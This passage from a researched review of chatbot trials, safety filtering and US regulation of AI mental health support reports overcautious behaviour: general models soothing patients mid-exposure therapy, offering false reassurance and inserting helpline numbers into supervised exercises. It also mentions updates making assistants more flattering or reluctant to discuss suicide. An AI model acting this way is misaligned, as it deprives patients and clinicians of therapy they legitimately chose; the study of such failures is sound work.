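Monitoring also differed. Staff corrected Therabot's replies and were on call for users of Kai, while Kuta and colleagues relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards. Luettgau and colleagues used software that checked every reply for harmful advice and replaced any it flagged before the participant saw it. Without that filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. At that rate, a million unfiltered conversations would include about 9,600 with a potentially harmful reply, although many of those replies would do no damage. Telling the model to be careful didn't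 noticeably reduce the number, which suggests that checking replies may help more than adding instructions to the prompt.

The models also change faster than researchers can publish. The three ChatGPT trials all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Kuta and colleagues' paper appeared about 13 months after their last participants finished. Their trial also involved two models, because ChatGPT switched free users to a smaller one when they reached their message limit. Only five of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues audited were available as a fixed, dated version, and developers can update some of the others without notice.

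Newer models are much more capable, so the old trials may underestimate what a current assistant can do. But an update can also make an assistant more flattering or more reluctant to discuss suicide, and a trial of the previous version can't show that. The finding that conversation with an AI can relieve low mood probably carries over to new versions, but a low rate of bad replies may not.

### Can safety training get in the way of therapy?

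Suhas and colleagues argue that the training that makes general models safe can make them bad therapists. Their main example is prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the patient describes the traumatic memory in detail and the therapist helps them keep their attention on it. The patient is supposed to feel distress during the session, because the aim is to learn that the memory is bearable. A therapist who changes the subject to something calming whenever the patient gets upset interrupts the treatment.

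The researchers gave four models 250 written scenarios from this treatment, 146 cognitive restructuring exercises and 29 more severe versions of those exercises. Three language models graded the replies on scales from 0 to 1. All four models scored above 0.9 for acknowledging the patient's feelings. In the most severe exposure scenarios, however, three of the four scored between 0.22 and 0.33 for whether their replies were therapeutically appropriate. They calmed patients in the middle of the exposure, offered false reassurance and inserted helpline numbers into a controlled exercise. In the more severe versions of the cognitive exercises, one model completed 71% of the tasks, down from 92%.

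The paper attributes its results to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards replies that people rate as helpful and harmless. This is a reasonable hypothesis because people usually prefer a comforting reply to an uncomfortable one, but a better test would compare the same model with and without this training. The results come from written scenarios and automated graders, so they don't show that any patient did worse. They are consistent, though, with the suggestion in two of the meta-analyses that chatbots help less with anxiety because they leave out exposure.

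Exposure to traumatic memories is a treatment that a clinician plans and supervises. When someone starts describing an assault to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, the assistant has no information on whether they have a therapist, are alone or have recently tried to harm themselves. Helping them calm down is therefore a defensible default. That default would be a mistake in a clinic's app, where a therapist has assigned the exposure exercise and is available if it goes badly.

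This is one reason to doubt that we can learn much about a chatbot's safety from its label. Nelson, Kalinich and Torous called the choice between specialized and general-purpose systems "the wrong question" in the title of a 2026 *JAMA* viewpoint. The Society for Digital Mental Health, by contrast, calls the distinction critical in *AI Mental Health Care* (2026).

The evidence doesn't clearly favour specialized chatbots or general assistants. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, a specialized chatbot and ChatGPT had similar results, and Suhas and colleagues cite a study in which general models corrected biased thinking better than therapeutic chatbots in 67% of the areas tested. But the distinction matters for deciding who is responsible. A company that sells a chatbot for depression has chosen its users and its purpose, and can reasonably be expected to run a trial. The maker of a general assistant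 has to plan for depressed users among everyone else. In both cases, testing should cover the complete product, including its instructions, filters and what happens after an alert.

### Small benefits and rare harms at scale

The first argument for letting general assistants offer support is that many people already use them for it. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help, according to a study described in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). Among users in severe distress, almost half have. In *Chatbot Safety* (2026), Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggests that chatbots could overtake human therapists in 2026 as a source of psychological support. He notes that 13.4% of American adults are in outpatient therapy, up from 9.5% since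 the pandemic.

Most people with depression don't get adequate treatment. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 23% receive minimally adequate care in high-income countries and 8% in poorer ones. If a general assistant lowers depression scores by even one point on average, it could do a lot of good among people who would otherwise get no help. Refusing to discuss feelings would also have a downside. Nobody has randomized distressed people to an assistant that refuses, but it seems unlikely that most of them would find a therapist instead.

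The case for restraint depends on harms that no trial has measured. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. If its products seriously harmed one user in 100,000, that would be 12,000 people, or 4,000 if the risk applied only to the third who look for emotional support. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 300,000 chatbot users with no such harm to rule out a rate of one in 100,000. The largest chatbot group in the trials of symptoms had fewer than 1,000.

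In practice the trial would also need a comparison group, and would have to be far larger. Suppose that 50 in every 100,000 people would be hospitalized for a mental health crisis during a certain period without an assistant, and 51 with one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the number needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.00101}{0.00001^2} \approx 79 \text{ million}$$

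No university could run such a trial. A company with a billion users would have enough participants, but it would also need their hospital records and a comparison group without the assistant. So nobody is likely to measure a harm this rare directly. Researchers would have to infer it from more common warning signs, such as conversations in which the assistant reinforces a delusion.

A large user base increases the number of people helped as well as the number harmed. If one in 100 of the 400 million people looking for support gained something worthwhile, that would be 4 million people. So neither the number harmed nor the number helped can settle the question alone. The disagreement is about how likely and how serious the harms are, and about how much a small, temporary improvement in mood should count against a death.

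General assistants call for extra caution because a bad update reaches every user of that version at once, while a bad therapist harms only their own patients. The trials also excluded many of the people most likely to be harmed, so there is little evidence about them. Both are stronger reasons to avoid promoting an assistant as a treatment than to stop it from responding kindly to someone who is sad. Supportive conversation and simple self-help exercises seem justified for people with mild symptoms. For people who are suicidal, psychotic or severely depressed, the trials provide almost no evidence that an assistant is an acceptable substitute for care.

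### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when it is intended to diagnose or treat a condition. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker run by the maker of a mental health app, reports that the agency had listed 1,614 authorizations of devices that use AI by 29 September 2026, and that none was a generative product for a mental health condition.

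What a company says about its product largely determines which rules apply. Moen explains that the FDA's guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, covers products that claim to help manage stress but not those that claim to help treat an anxiety disorder. A general assistant can therefore avoid review by making no claim to treat a disorder, even if many people with anxiety disorders use it. This gives companies a good reason not to exaggerate, but the products with the most users may face less scrutiny than a small app that openly tries to treat depression.

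In November 2025, the FDA asked an advisory committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that used generative AI to treat someone with major depression who didn't want ordinary therapy. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the advisers hesitated to recommend it for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide, without a clinician's oversight. They were also concerned about selling a therapy chatbot over the counter.

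In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper asking how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI and how to monitor them once they are on the market. The agency described the paper as a request for feedback (FDA, 2026), and MedTech Dive notes that it is not new policy or guidance. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, clinicians and companies sent hundreds of comments before the consultation closed in October.

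One idea in the paper is that the developer of a general model could submit a file about it, which device makers could then refer to. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that the file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. This is sensible because the instructions and monitoring around a model can vary a lot.

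The FDA is also running a pilot program, TEMPO, for digital health devices, including some for depression and anxiety. It chose the first manufacturer in July 2026 (FDA, 2026). Moen notes that devices in the pilot must be intended for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The agency is thus favouring supervised hybrids before any trial has shown that they work better than a chatbot alone, which is a reasonable precaution while rare harms remain unmeasured.

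Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, also decides whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended purpose. American states have gone further in some respects. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A California law passed that October requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and its definition of a companion chatbot may be broad enough to cover some general assistants. The California law is more relevant to general assistants because few of them are marketed as therapy, and it governs what happens in a conversation whatever the company calls it.

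### How should a general assistant respond?

The trials support some design choices but provide little evidence about others. In the table, "precautionary" means the choice is based on reasoning about possible harms, not on a randomized comparison.

| Choice | Basis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss low mood and offer simple exercises | Trial-supported, weakly | Chatbots beat no chatbot for depression, including ChatGPT in one small trial |
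| Make no claim to treat depression or match a therapist | Trial-supported | No trial has shown that a general assistant does either |
| Don't design for attachment or longer use | Trial-supported, in part | Relationship-seeking AI brought no lasting gain, and longer access to Mindsurf didn't help |
| Recommend human care when symptoms are severe or persist | Precautionary | Human guidance added more in severe depression, but nobody has tested an assistant's referrals |
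| Respond directly to signs of a crisis and offer a helpline | Precautionary | Most trials excluded people at high risk |
| Measure users' outcomes and repeat this for new versions | Precautionary | Results from one version may not apply to the next |

A referral should be more specific than "consider seeing a professional". An assistant could ask how long the problem has lasted and whether the person can still work and sleep, then help them find a local service or write down what to tell a doctor. The Mindsurf results are encouraging because women with the app became more likely to see a therapist. Clinicians can also help. KUOW's *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* describes an argument in *JAMA Psychiatry* that clinicians should routinely ask patients whether they use AI for emotional support.

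Crisis responses involve a trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. In the Spring Health pilot, all ten alerts were false alarms, and the study by Suhas and colleagues shows that models can bring up helplines when doing so gets in the way. An assistant that answers every mention of grief with a helpline number may teach people to hide what they feel, but one that waits for an explicit statement will miss people who only hint. Asking directly about suicide before deciding what to do would probably reduce both errors, and the assistant could continue the conversation after giving the number. A company could compare versions of that response by whether people said they had contacted someone.

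Claims about an assistant's ability to provide therapy should be accurate in conversation as well as in advertisements. If a user asks whether the assistant can replace their therapist, an accurate answer is that it may help with mild low mood, but the evidence is limited and stopping treatment could be dangerous. Saying "I'm not a therapist" is not enough if the assistant then runs weekly sessions as though it were one.

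Companies are better placed than anyone else to monitor outcomes. With users' consent, a company could send the PHQ-9 to a random sample of people who discuss their mood, and repeat it a month later. When a new model is ready, the company could randomly assign volunteers to the old or the new version. It would need a few hundred people per version to compare symptoms and a few thousand to compare serious events, which is a small share of a billion users. Outside researchers should have access to the results, because a company that finds its new model makes people feel worse will have a strong commercial reason not to disclose it.
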